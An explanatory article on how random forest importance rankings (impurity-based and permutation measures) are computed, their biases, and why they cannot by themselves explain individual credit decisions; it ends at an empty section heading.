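# Can random forest importance rankings explain credit decisions?

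## Credit decisions, random forests and importance rankings

A random forest is a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Lenders and credit researchers use forests to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay, based on inputs such as savings, income and past missed payments. For any fitted forest, standard software can compute an importance ranking, which orders the model's inputs by a single score for each. If savings ranks first in a lender's forest and the lender refuses an applicant, did savings decide the case?

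A random forest's importance ranking cannot explain a credit decision on its own. It summarises the model across all the applicants in a dataset, whereas a refusal concerns one person. The meaning of an importance score also depends on what the modeller trained the forest to predict.

### From score to decision

*Scoring and Modeling* (FDIC, 2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's 2007 credit card manual for US bank examiners, describes the usual steps in building a credit score. A bank gathers records of past accounts and sorts them into good and bad. For mainstream ("prime") customers, bad usually means a payment 90 days late, an account written off or an adverse public record such as a bankruptcy. The sample normally holds at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Modellers then narrow a list of candidate inputs, sometimes hundreds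 long, to the few that best separate good accounts from bad, leaving out any that the law forbids, such as race. A traditional scorecard gives points for each answer and adds them up to get the score. A random forest produces the score from decision trees instead.

The lender then picks a cutoff and lends to applicants who score at or above it. To choose the cutoff, the lender weighs the revenue from approving more people against the extra losses they bring. Some banks send everyone within a set band around the cutoff to a human reviewer. Others combine two scores, typically their own and a credit bureau's, and have to decide what to do with people who pass one and fail the other.

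The forest produces a score, and the lender sets the cutoff and any other lending rules. An applicant who scores 0.71 gets the loan if the cutoff is 0.70 and is refused if it is 0.75, but the importance ranking computed from the forest's splits is the same in both cases. If the lender refused the applicant because of their bureau score, the reason may not be among the forest's inputs.

A score of 0.71 doesn't necessarily mean a 71% chance of repayment. Most scores only rank applicants by risk, as the FDIC manual points out, and a bank has to calibrate them against actual default rates before reading them as probabilities. Regulators expect lenders to keep checking their scores. *Comment for 1002.2*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on the US rule against discrimination in lending, suggests looking at the delinquency rate within each score interval.

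### Repayment or past approvals

Fitting a model requires past applicants whose outcome, called the label, is already recorded. In lending, the label is commonly either whether the borrower repaid or whether a lender approved the application.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes models that reproduce people's past judgements from models that find patterns that predict an outcome, such as those used to grant loans based on the repayment histories of similar borrowers. The legal definition of a statistically sound scoring system in the eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* is closer to the second kind, since it requires an empirical comparison of creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants.

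Academic work often uses approvals anyway, because the data are public. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires US mortgage lenders to report their applications and what happened to them. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) builds its label from those reports, with 1 for a loan that the lender approved or made and 0 for a denial. A small decision tree fitted to the 2018 data splits first on the debt-to-income ratio. This reflects how underwriters behaved in 2018, but the tree has no information on whether heavily indebted borrowers went on to miss payments. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) models 2,067,993 mortgage applications from the same year, of which lenders denied 6.5%, and recognizes that the decisions themselves may be biased.

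HMDA data don't record default or late payment, as *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) notes. That study therefore fits its model of late payment to separate data from the mortgage company Fannie Mae, and applies it to HMDA applicants using four variables that both sources record. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) fits a forest to HMDA data and nevertheless describes those data as reflecting the default imbalance common in lending portfolios.

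If savings rank first in a forest trained to predict repayment, they helped separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not. In a forest trained to predict approval, the same ranking means that savings helped reproduce loan officers' decisions, including their mistakes and prejudices. If the officers overrated home ownership, for example, home equity would rank high in the approval forest even if homeowners repaid no better than anyone else.

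Repayment labels are also incomplete, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have repaid. Banks fill in the missing outcomes by assumption, a procedure known as reject inference. Without it, the forest is trained only on applicants the old policy accepted. If a lender used to require substantial savings, few of its borrowers will have low savings, and savings may then rank low in importance because the old policy already screened for them.

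### How a forest arrives at a score

Savings, home equity and debt burden are enough to show the mechanics. We standardise each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that 0 is the average applicant and +1 is one standard deviation above average. We then reverse the sign of debt burden so that higher values are better for the applicant on all three inputs. A debt burden of +1 therefore means lighter debts than average, and −2 means very heavy ones.

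Savings and home equity have a correlation of 0.9, so people with a lot of one tend to have a lot of the other. If the relationship is a straight line, applicants at +1 on savings average +0.9 on home equity, and savings account for 81% of the variance in home equity (0.9 squared). Debt burden is independent of both, so knowing someone's savings doesn't help predict their debts. Savings and home equity both measure household wealth, and real lending data contain many inputs that overlap in this way.

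A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no conditions, called splits. Suppose 800 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid. The first split might separate the 400 with savings below −0.3, of whom 270 repaid (67.5%), from the other 600, of whom 530 repaid (88%). The tree can then split the low savers by debt burden. Of the 200 with heavier debts than average, 110 repaid, compared with 160 of the 200 with lighter debts. Splitting continues until the groups are small or contain only borrowers who repaid or only borrowers who did not. These final groups are called leaves, and the tree's prediction for a new applicant is the repayment rate in her leaf. If the low savers with heavy debts form a leaf, the prediction for a new applicant in that group is 55%.

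The computer finds each split by trying every possible cut point on every input available to it and keeping the cut that leaves the two groups least mixed between repayers and non-repayers. The usual measure of mixing is the Gini impurity.

Single trees are easy to read but unreliable. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* (2020) explains that a slight change to one observation can alter a tree's whole structure. The statistician Leo Breiman proposed the random forest as a remedy. In *Random Forests* (2001), he grew many trees, used two sources of randomness to make them differ, and combined their predictions.

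Resampling is one source of chance. For each tree, the computer draws 1,000 borrowers at random from the 1,000 on file, putting each name back after drawing it, so some borrowers turn up two or three times and others never. This is called bootstrap resampling. The probability that a given borrower is left out is (1 − 1/1000) to the power 1000, or about 0.37. The borrowers left out of a tree's sample are its out-of-bag applicants. To test the forest, one predicts each borrower's outcome using only the trees grown without that borrower, and compares the prediction with what happened. In a forest of 500 trees, the default in the R package randomForest, each borrower is out of bag for about 184 trees. Breiman reported evidence that the resulting error estimate is as accurate as one from a separate test set as large as the training set.

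The other source of chance is that at every split the computer picks a few inputs at random and searches only those. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, give the usual recommendation for yes-or-no labels as the square root of the number of inputs, which is about five for a file with 24. The HMDA forest in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* instead searches half of the inputs at each split. With the three inputs of the example and two allowed per split, savings are missing from one split in three on average. The computer must then choose between home equity and debt burden, and home equity carries most of the same information as savings.

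Breiman justifies weakening the trees in this way with an upper bound on the forest's error, ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s is the strength of the trees, roughly how far they favour the right answer on average, and ρ is the correlation between the trees' errors (not between the inputs). Trees that are a little weaker but make different mistakes can produce a better forest. On one of Breiman's test sets, 1,000 German credit applicants with 24 inputs, the individual trees misclassified 33.3% of applicants and the forest 24.4%.

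In Breiman's original random forest, each tree casts one vote. For a credit score, it is more natural to average the repayment rates from the leaves. If five trees give an applicant 0.90, 0.60, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.70, her score is 0.71. All five trees would vote that she will repay, since each rate is above one half, but a lender with a cutoff of 0.75 for the average would refuse her.

Adding trees does not make a forest overfit, and its predictions settle fairly quickly, but its importance rankings take longer. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026) point out in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* that when several inputs are nearly identical, the choice among them at a split is close to random. This barely affects the predictions but does affect which input looks important. A lender's forest can therefore produce stable scores and an unstable ranking.

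### Where the rankings come from

A forest of 500 trees is too large for a person to read, and Breiman called forests "impenetrable" as far as simple interpretations go. In 2001 he proposed a partial solution, now known as permutation importance, which he described as "only a beginning". It shuffles one input's values among the out-of-bag cases and measures how much the error rises. In one demonstration, Breiman used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict each member's party. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest using only that issue misclassified 4.3% of members, about the same as a forest using all 16.

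The other standard measure, impurity-based importance, adds up the reduction in mixing from all the splits on an input. It takes almost no extra computation, because the algorithm already calculates these reductions while growing the trees. The 2001 paper contains only the permutation measure, though many accounts attribute both to it. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* dates the impurity measure to 2002, and Biau and Scornet date it to 2003.

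Credit researchers use the rankings for choosing inputs and for interpretation. In *PDx* (2025), a system for predicting default in digital lending, the modellers rank the inputs with an initial forest, select among them by rank, and then fit the final model. *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026) recommends importance scores for both uses. Errors in a ranking matter more for interpretation. If a ranking wrongly places home equity low on the list and the modeller drops it, the predictions will hardly suffer, because savings carries much of the same information. But someone who reads the same ranking as an explanation of why people get loans will wrongly conclude that home equity does not matter.

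### Four readings of "drives"

People who interpret rankings often use words like "drives" and "determines". *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) compared a forest with a logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs. Both models had the same top five inputs in nearly the same order, and the paper concluded that the "primary drivers of loan repayment prediction" are stable. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that the number of delinquent credit lines came first in all five models for which it ranked inputs, and described the top inputs' "critical role in determining default risk". Driving a model's prediction is different from determining a borrower's risk, and "drives" could mean at least four things here.

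Explaining credit decisions could mean showing what the model relies on, that is, how much worse the forest would predict, or how differently it would score people, without the information in an input. This reading is closest to what importance measures compute, but the ranking still depends on the method. *FLEX* (2025) ranks the inputs of a forest trained on loan decisions in two ways. One uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, and the other counts how often each input changes in a search for alterations that would flip the decision. Both methods put the applicant's credit score far ahead, but they ranked the wealth variables differently. Bank assets came joint fourth on one list and eighth on the other, while residential assets came tenth and sixth. The importance values of the wealth variables were tiny, and on the flip-based list they were smaller than their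 own spread, so the order among these variables is not very reliable.

"Drives" could also refer to the reason a lender refused one particular applicant. For example, an applicant might be at +1.2 on savings, +1.0 on home equity and −2 on debt burden, and score just below the cutoff. Savings may top the importance ranking, but if the forest treats higher savings as safer, her savings helped her, and her debts are the more likely reason for the refusal. This reading matters legally because Regulation B requires creditors to notify applicants of the action they take.

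It could also mean identifying what causes repayment, such as whether a household would repay more reliably if it had more savings and nothing else changed. A forest can rank savings first because savings help people keep paying after a job loss, or because people with steady jobs also tend to save. In the default study, delinquent credit lines predict default well because they record the same kind of behaviour, but deleting them from someone's file would not make that person repay more reliably.

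Finally, it could mean what explains a group gap, a difference between two groups' average outcomes, such as their refusal rates. That depends on how the model uses each input and how much the groups differ on it, but an ordinary importance ranking does not compare groups. An input can rank first and contribute little to the gap because both groups have similar values on it. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* reports that race and gender ranked below inputs such as credit score and income. There could still be a wide gap between racial groups if the higher-ranked inputs act as proxies for race, meaning they carry much of the same information.

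## How impurity-based importance is computed and what biases it

The importance ranking that software reports for a random forest is usually impurity-based. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, note that this measure is the default for almost every tree-based model in scikit-learn, a popular Python machine-learning library.

### One split by hand

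A node is any group of borrowers in a tree, from the full sample down to the leaves. Its Gini impurity is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. If a share p of the borrowers defaulted, this equals 2p(1 − p), the probability that two borrowers drawn at random from the node (with replacement) had different outcomes. The impurity is 0 if everyone repaid or everyone defaulted, and it peaks at 0.5 when half defaulted.

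If 20 of 100 past borrowers defaulted, the group's impurity is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Suppose a split at median savings gives 50 high savers with 5 defaults and 50 low savers with 15. Their impurities are 0.18 and 0.42. The groups are the same size, so the average is 0.30, and the split reduces the impurity by 0.02.

An input's importance adds up these decreases over all the nodes split on that input, weights each by the share of borrowers in the node, and averages over the trees:

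I(X) = (1/T) · Σ(trees) Σ(nodes split on X) (m/n) · [G − (m₁/m)·G₁ − (m₂/m)·G₂]

Here T is the number of trees, n is the number of borrowers in a tree's sample, m is the number in the node, and G is the node's impurity. Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two groups the split creates.

The tree can then split the 50 low savers by debt burden. If the 25 with heavier debts had 12 defaults and the 25 with lighter debts had 3, the average impurity in this half falls from 0.42 to 0.355, a decrease of 0.065. Only half the borrowers are in the node, so the split adds 0.032 to the importance of debt burden. Savings, with 0.02, come second, even though the tree split on them first. If the software rescales the scores to add up to 1, as it often does, savings get 0.38 and debt burden 0.62.

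The two scores total 0.052, which is the difference between the impurity at the top of the tree (0.32) and the average impurity in its three leaves (0.268). This holds for any tree. If the tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one outcome, the scores add up to 0.32, even if the inputs have nothing to do with default.

### What the scores estimate in theory

*Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2013) derives what the measure estimates in an idealised forest with categorical inputs, infinitely many trees and infinitely many observations. Each tree chooses the input for a split at random, without using the outcomes, gives every value of that input its own branch, and continues until it has used all the inputs. An input's importance is the information it adds about the outcome, averaged over all the sets of other inputs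 that the tree might already have used. The score is zero if and only if the input is irrelevant, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome, whichever other inputs are known. Including irrelevant inputs doesn't change the scores of the others. The main proofs use entropy, another measure of mixing, but the results carry over to Gini impurity.

Ordinary forests search several inputs at each split and take the best one, which breaks the guarantee. Louppe and colleagues demonstrated this by predicting which digit a seven-segment display shows from which segments are lit. The seven scores always totalled 3.32, the number of bits needed to identify one digit out of ten. But when the trees searched all seven segments at each split instead of picking one at random, the score of the lower-left segment rose from 0.66 to 0.84 and that of the lower-right segment fell from 0.22 to 0.12. Trees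 tend to split on strong inputs first, so weaker inputs get credit only for reducing the impurity that remains. An input can even score zero if the trees always choose a slightly better near-copy instead.

Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, analysed the splitting rule that ordinary forests use. Each input's score converges to the variance of its contribution to the outcome if the outcome is a number, the inputs are independent, their effects add up, and the trees stop growing while their leaves still hold many observations. If the effects are also linear and the inputs have the same spread, an input with twice the coefficient gets four times the importance.

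The theorem needs all of these conditions. When effects interact, as in the small tree above, where debts separated borrowers mainly among those with low savings, two equally valid trees can give the same input different scores, so only an average over many trees is meaningful. When inputs are correlated, the theory determines their total importance but not each input's share. Scornet calls an extension to classification "not straightforward". Repayment is a yes/no outcome, credit inputs are correlated and forests usually grow deep trees, so neither theorem establishes what a lender's own ranking estimates.

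### More cut points, more lucky splits

Among 100 borrowers, savings recorded to the dollar have up to 99 possible cut points, while a yes/no indicator has one. An unordered category such as loan purpose can be split into two groups in 7 ways if it has four values, and in 524,287 ways if it has twenty and the software tries every grouping.

Suppose neither savings nor the indicator is related to default. If the indicator splits the 100 borrowers into equal halves, it has about a 2.3% chance of reducing the impurity by 0.02 or more. With twenty unrelated indicators of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is 37%. Savings also give the computer many attempts, because they can be split at 99 cut points. Neighbouring cuts differ by only one borrower, so together they amount to fewer than 99 independent chances, but considerably more than one. *Bias in random forest variable importance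 measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) compares this to multiple testing, where someone who runs many tests is likely to find a good result by luck.

A larger sample does not remove this bias. Li and Melikechi (2026) proved in *Just add noise* that when no input predicts the outcome, the probability that the first split uses a continuous input rather than a categorical one approaches 1 as the sample grows. Impurity reductions that arise by chance shrink in larger samples, but they shrink more slowly for the best of many cuts than for a single cut. The proof also shows that the winning cuts tend to put only a tiny fraction of the sample on one side.

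### Why noise earns importance

The standard formula measures an input's reductions in impurity on the same borrowers used to choose the splits. On those borrowers, a split can never increase the average impurity, so lucky splits raise an input's score and no other splits offset them. An irrelevant input would score about zero if the reductions from its splits were measured on new borrowers.

Most of this happens near the bottom of the tree. Take a node with four borrowers, one of whom defaulted, so that its impurity is 0.375. Even if savings are irrelevant, the defaulter has the lowest or highest savings of the four half the time, and a single split then removes all the impurity. An irrelevant yes/no indicator with equally common values allows this only if the other three borrowers all have the opposite value, which happens one time in eight. The tree also cannot reuse the indicator below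 a split on it, because everyone in a branch then has the same value, but it can keep splitting on savings until the leaves are pure. Each such node adds little to a feature's importance because it holds few borrowers, but a deep tree has many of them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that the expected total importance of irrelevant inputs is at most a constant times d·log(np)/k, where d is the depth of the trees, n the number of observations, p the number of inputs and k the smallest leaf size allowed. Raising the minimum leaf size from 5 borrowers to 50 lowers this limit at least tenfold. If all the inputs are categorical, n drops out of the formula. The result assumes that the irrelevant inputs are independent of the relevant ones, which is rarely true of credit data.

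Li and Melikechi calculated how noise distorts the relative importance of two inputs that both affect the outcome. In their example, the outcome is the sum of a continuous input, a yes/no input and random noise, each with the same variance. The two inputs matter equally, but in fully grown trees the continuous one receives two thirds of the importance and the yes/no one a third. A tree can split on the yes/no input only once along any branch, so all the remaining variation, including the noise, counts toward the continuous input's importance.

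### How large the bias is in simulations

Strobl and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 120 observations, each with a yes/no outcome and five inputs. One input was continuous, and the others were categorical with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of the inputs was related to the outcome, impurity-based importance still strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories.

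They then made the two-valued input the only informative one, with an outcome rate of 30% in one group and 70% in the other. The measure failed to identify it, and the input's average score was only slightly higher than when it had been uninformative. Predicting from that input alone would give a 30% error rate, but the standard forest was wrong 40.3% of the time because it kept splitting on irrelevant inputs.

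Zhou and Hooker used the same five types of input with 1,000 observations and trees at most five splits deep. For a yes/no outcome, the two-valued input ranked first on average only when its correlation with the outcome exceeded 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, the outcome rates in the two groups are 40% and 60%, so a gap of 20 percentage points was barely enough to outrank four inputs of pure noise.

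These samples are small for consumer lending. A forest fitted to two million mortgage applications, with thousands in each leaf, would show much less of this bias. The bias would return if the same forest grew its trees down to single applicants, because it depends on the number of borrowers in each node as well as the number in the file.

Statisticians know this bias well, but it is still easy to miss in practice. Porvatov and colleagues describe the impurity measure as naturally handling a mix of yes/no, categorical and continuous inputs, but these simulations show it failing on such a mix. Lasong, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana*, used Gini importance to rank the inputs of a forest fitted to data on 387 women. A knowledge score with six observed values came second, although it was not significant in a regression.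 They suggested that the score had a non-linear effect or interacted with other inputs. They may be right, but most of the other inputs had only two values, so the bias could have produced the same ranking.

### Corrections

Strobl and colleagues recommend a different kind of forest, available in R as cforest. At each split, it selects the input with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories. They also found that bootstrap resampling favours inputs with many categories, because duplicated observations exaggerate accidental patterns, so they draw 63.2% of the observations without replacement instead. In their simulation, this reduced the error rate from 40.3% to 33.8%. However, cforest is much slower than a standard forest. With 1,000 observations and 50 inputs, Li and Melikechi timed cforest at 363 seconds and a standard forest at 1.2 seconds.

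Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Sandri and Zuccolotto (2008) added artificial inputs that resemble the real ones but carry no information, and measured the importance they received. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a version that is almost as fast to compute as the standard measure.

Zhou and Hooker use the out-of-bag borrowers, those left out of a tree's bootstrap sample. They define a node's impurity as the probability that a borrower from the tree's own sample and an out-of-bag borrower in the same node had different outcomes. In the worked split, the default rates were 10% among high savers and 30% among low savers. If the out-of-bag borrowers show the same rates, the decrease is still 0.02. If their default rate is 20% in both groups, the impurities are 0.26 and 0.38, which average 0.32, and the decrease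 is zero. If their rates are reversed, the decrease is −0.02. For an irrelevant input, the chance gains and losses cancel out, and Zhou and Hooker proved that its average score is zero.

Li and colleagues proposed a similar out-of-bag measure a few months later. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) shows that both measures are special cases of one formula, which combines the two kinds of impurity and adds a penalty where the training and out-of-bag rates differ.

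The newest remedy, from Li and Melikechi, keeps the standard forest algorithm but adds a tiny random number, between −0.0001 and 0.0001, to every coded category. The zeros and ones remain far apart, but every value is distinct, so a yes/no input has as many possible cut points as savings. They tested this on simulated data with 200 observations and 50 inputs, half continuous and half yes/no, with five informative inputs of each type. The probability that an informative input outscored an uninformative one was 0.80 in a standard forest, 0.92 with Zhou and Hooker's correction and 0.94 with the added noise. On 33 benchmark datasets, the noise had no systematic effect on prediction accuracy.

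They also tried it on a version of the German credit data from Breiman's tests with 20 inputs, 17 of them categorical. They added a shuffled copy of each input, which has the same values but no connection to the outcome, and ran a selection procedure designed to keep false selections to about 10%. Using the standard forest's importance scores, the procedure selected 6.7 shuffled copies on average, including the copies of all three continuous inputs every time. With the added noise, it selected none.

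In the example with two equally important inputs, the remedy changes their shares from two thirds and one third to one half each, but random variation still counts as importance and is now split evenly between them. On a thyroid dataset, the corrected selection also dropped two inputs that doctors consider informative.

Switching to Shapley values does not remove the bias either. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, simulated 50 inputs, five of them informative, with between 2 and 51 values each. Average Shapley values ranked an informative input above an uninformative one 82% of the time. Their correction calculates the range each Shapley value could take if two extra observations with unknown outcomes landed in the leaves, and uses the smallest value in that range. This raised the figure to 83%, and a correction based on out-of-bag data raised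 it to 85%. Both gains are small, and the simulation was repeated only five times.

### Savings against a yes/no indicator

Savings in dollars can differ for nearly every applicant, which gives a tree many possible cut points, whereas an indicator for sex or for a particular racial group has only one. Lenders are not allowed to score applicants on race, so savings and race appear together mostly in research models, including those people cite in disputes about whether wealth or race explains who gets a loan.

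Li and Melikechi's theorem can be used to estimate roughly how large the bias could be. Suppose savings and the indicator each account for 10% of the variation in an outcome, and the other 80% is unpredictable. In fully grown trees, the indicator gets 10% of the importance and savings get 90%, because the splits on savings absorb all the unpredictable variation. The theorem assumes a numerical outcome, independent inputs and no resampling, so a real credit forest would give different figures. However, their experiments with ordinary forests also showed a bias towards continuous inputs. Loan repayment is hard to predict, so the unpredictable share is large.

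The way the lender records the data also affects the scores. Savings recorded in five bands instead of dollars have only four possible cut points, so they lose most of their advantage. If the lender stores race as five separate yes/no columns, each column gets its own score, and race will look less important than it is unless someone adds the five scores together, as Zhou and Hooker do for their categorical inputs.

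The race indicator may well carry little information, but a low rank therefore does not prove it. A modeller can test a ranking by adding a shuffled copy of savings, which cannot predict anything, and refitting the forest. If the copy ranks above the race indicator, savings might outrank race because it has more distinct values.

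## How permutation importance is computed and what it measures

Breiman's permutation importance shuffles one input's values across borrowers and measures how much worse the forest then predicts. It does this on borrowers the forest did not train on, so an input gains no importance from splits that fit the training data only by chance.

### Shuffling one column

Breiman's procedure goes tree by tree and uses each tree's out-of-bag borrowers. To find the importance of savings, the computer:

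1. runs a tree's out-of-bag borrowers through that tree and records the error;
2. shuffles the savings figures among those borrowers, leaving their other inputs and their repayment records alone;
3. runs the altered records through the same tree and records the new error;
4. subtracts the first error from the second.

The average difference over all the trees is the importance of savings. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, write it as

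I(X) = (1/T) · Σ(trees) [error with X shuffled − original error]

where T is the number of trees. The computer never refits the forest, so the calculation is cheap.

A lender can also set aside some applicants before training, score them with the whole forest, shuffle one column and score them again. This works for any model. It also tests the averaged score the lender uses, whereas the out-of-bag version tests the trees one at a time, and a single tree predicts worse than the forest.

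The error can be any measure of performance. With squared error, the importance of input X_j is

I(X_j) = E[(Y − f(X with X_j shuffled))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²]

where Y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, f is the predicted probability of default, and E is the average over borrowers.

The one-split tree from the impurity example divides 100 borrowers into 50 high savers, of whom 5 default, and 50 low savers, of whom 15 default, so it predicts a 10% chance of default for the first group and 30% for the second. If new borrowers default at the same rates, the average squared error is 0.09 among high savers and 0.21 among low savers, or 0.15 overall. Shuffling the savings values gives half the borrowers a prediction of 10% and half a prediction of 30%, regardless of their real savings. The error rises to 0.17, so the importance of savings is 0.02.

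### Why shuffling costs twice the variance

The tree's predictions are 0.1 and 0.3, equally common, so their variance is 0.01. The importance of savings is exactly twice that. Gregorutti and colleagues proved that this holds for any additive model, meaning one in which each input makes its own contribution and the contributions add up:

Y = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + ε

Here ε is the unpredictable part, which averages zero whatever the inputs are. Suppose the model has learned these contributions correctly. Its error before shuffling is then just ε. Now give each borrower the value X_j′ of another borrower chosen at random. The contributions of all the other inputs cancel, and the new error is

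ε + f_j(X_j) − f_j(X_j′)

Squaring this and averaging gives three terms. The first is the average of ε², which is the original error and drops out when the two errors are subtracted. The second multiplies ε by the difference between the two contributions, and it averages zero. What remains is the average squared difference between two independent draws of the same contribution, which is twice its variance:

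I(X_j) = 2 · Var(f_j(X_j))

Using the average savings figure for everyone would reduce the model's accuracy by one variance. Shuffling reduces it by two, because the model also uses somebody else's savings figure.

In a linear model, input X_j contributes its value times a coefficient β, so its importance is 2β²·Var(X_j). Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, show that when the model is fitted by least squares and the importance is averaged over shuffles, the sample version of this formula holds exactly, even if the true relationship is not linear.

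Squaring the coefficient removes the direction of the effect, so savings that lower the predicted risk and debts that raise it both get positive importance.

The formula also fails when inputs interact. Suppose savings and debt burden are independent and standardised, and the prediction is simply their product. The variance of the predictions is 1. Shuffling either input raises the squared error by 2, so their importances add up to 4. In an additive model with independent inputs and the same prediction variance, they would add up to 2. Each input's importance includes the whole increase in error from losing the interaction, so permutation importances do not divide up a fixed total, and rescaling them to percentages wrongly suggests that they do.

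Correlated inputs are another problem, because shuffling one of them creates applicants unlike any in the forest's training data. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) proposed a restricted form of shuffling that takes the other inputs into account.

### The applicants, the shuffles and the scaling

The variance in the formula depends on which applicants are evaluated. Suppose a past bankruptcy raises the predicted probability of default by 30 percentage points, and 2% of applicants have one. With squared error and additive effects, its importance is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.3², or about 0.0035. If renting a home raises the prediction by 10 percentage points and half the applicants rent, its importance is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.005. Renting ranks higher, although a bankruptcy raises an applicant's prediction by three times as much.

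If the lender applied the same model to a pool in which 10% of applicants had been bankrupt, bankruptcy's importance would rise to 0.016 and it would rank first. If nobody had been bankrupt, shuffling the column would change nothing. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, derive the same dependence on the pool for any yes/no input under squared error. The rise in error from shuffling is proportional to the input's variance, and it grows with the average size of the input's effect and with how much that effect differs between people.

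Because the shuffle is random, a single shuffle of a small held-out sample might give many borrowers savings close to their own, which would make the importance too low. Fisher and colleagues remove this source of error by pairing every borrower with the savings of every other borrower. For two million applications, this takes about four trillion predictions, so they also suggest a version that needs far fewer, which cuts the sample in half and swaps the savings figures between the halves. The out-of-bag method makes a new shuffle for every tree, which is one reason to grow more trees than accurate prediction requires. Porvatov and colleagues quote a remark by Breiman and his collaborator Adele Cutler about sometimes using up to 5,000 trees to get stable importances.

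Some packages also divide the average rise in error by its standard error across the trees, which gives a z-score. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trees, so growing ten times as many trees roughly triples every z-score, even though the data and the accuracy stay the same. Scaling can also change the ranking. An input with an average rise of 0.010 and a standard error of 0.002 has a z-score of 5, so it ranks below an input with a rise of 0.004 and a standard error of 0.0005, which has a z-score of 8.

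Fisher and colleagues divide the shuffled error by the original error instead, and call the ratio model reliance. A value of 1 means shuffling doesn't change the error, and 2 means shuffling doubles it. In the savings tree the ratio is 0.17/0.15, or 1.13. The ratio and the difference rank the inputs within one model in the same order, but they may rank inputs from different models differently, because the same rise in error is a larger proportion of a smaller original error.

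### Accuracy and rare outcomes

For yes/no outcomes, Breiman's original measure uses the error rate, the share of cases the model misclassifies. In the savings tree, both predicted probabilities of default are below 50%, so the tree classifies everyone as a repayer and is wrong about 20 borrowers in 100. Shuffling savings doesn't change those classifications, so by this measure savings have an importance of exactly zero, although low savers default three times as often as high savers. More data would not help, because shuffling never moves a prediction across the 50% line.

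The problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. Lenders denied 6.5% of the 2018 mortgage applications in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, so a model that predicts approval for everyone is 93.5% accurate. Suppose a forest correctly identifies 20% of the denials, and shuffling the debt-to-income ratio cuts this to 10%. The forest now catches half as many denials, but if its errors on approved applicants stay the same, its overall error rate rises by only 0.65 percentage points (10% of 6.5%).

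Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013) explain in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* why approved applicants add so little to the importance score. Trees trained on unbalanced data predict the rare class only for very specific combinations of inputs, and random shuffling seldom produces one. Nearly all members of the common class are therefore classified correctly before and after the shuffle. Shuffling reduces accuracy more in the rare class, but that class has little weight in the average.

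Their remedy replaces the error rate with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. For a credit model, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every defaulter has a higher predicted risk than every repayer. Shuffling savings lowers the savings tree's AUC from 0.66 to 0.5, so savings get an importance of 0.16 instead of zero.

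Janitza and colleagues compared permutation importance based on the error rate with a version based on AUC, using simulated data with 15 informative inputs and 50 irrelevant ones. They varied the share of the rare class from 50% to 1%. With balanced classes, the two measures performed equally well. With 500 observations and a rare class of 1%, the error-rate version no longer separated informative inputs from irrelevant ones, while the AUC version still did. With 1,000 observations, both performed well until the rare class fell below 10%. Strong effects were easier to detect than weak ones throughout. They also tested the measures on 2,613 real observations of plant RNA editing, adding a shuffled copy of each of the 43 inputs. The AUC version's advantage was largest when the rare class made up between 5% and 15% of the data, a range that includes the share of denials in the mortgage data.

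With two million applications, even a small rise in the error rate would be distinguishable from chance, so those results overstate the danger of missing an informative input in a file that large. The threshold problem remains at any sample size. The AUC version changes only how importance is measured, so trees that rarely predict a denial will still rarely predict one.

Janitza and colleagues released their measure in the R package party, and other researchers have adopted it. *Compensation of feature selection biases accompanied with improved predictive performance* includes it because measures based on the error rate favour the larger class, and combines it with other importance measures to select inputs. *Upward Lightning at the Gaisberg Tower* trains forests on two thirds of its data and reports the fall in AUC on the remaining third.

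AUC depends only on how the model orders applicants, which suits a lender that approves everyone above a cutoff. Squared error is more useful to a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities, because the size of each probability affects the rate.

### Equally accurate models, different importances

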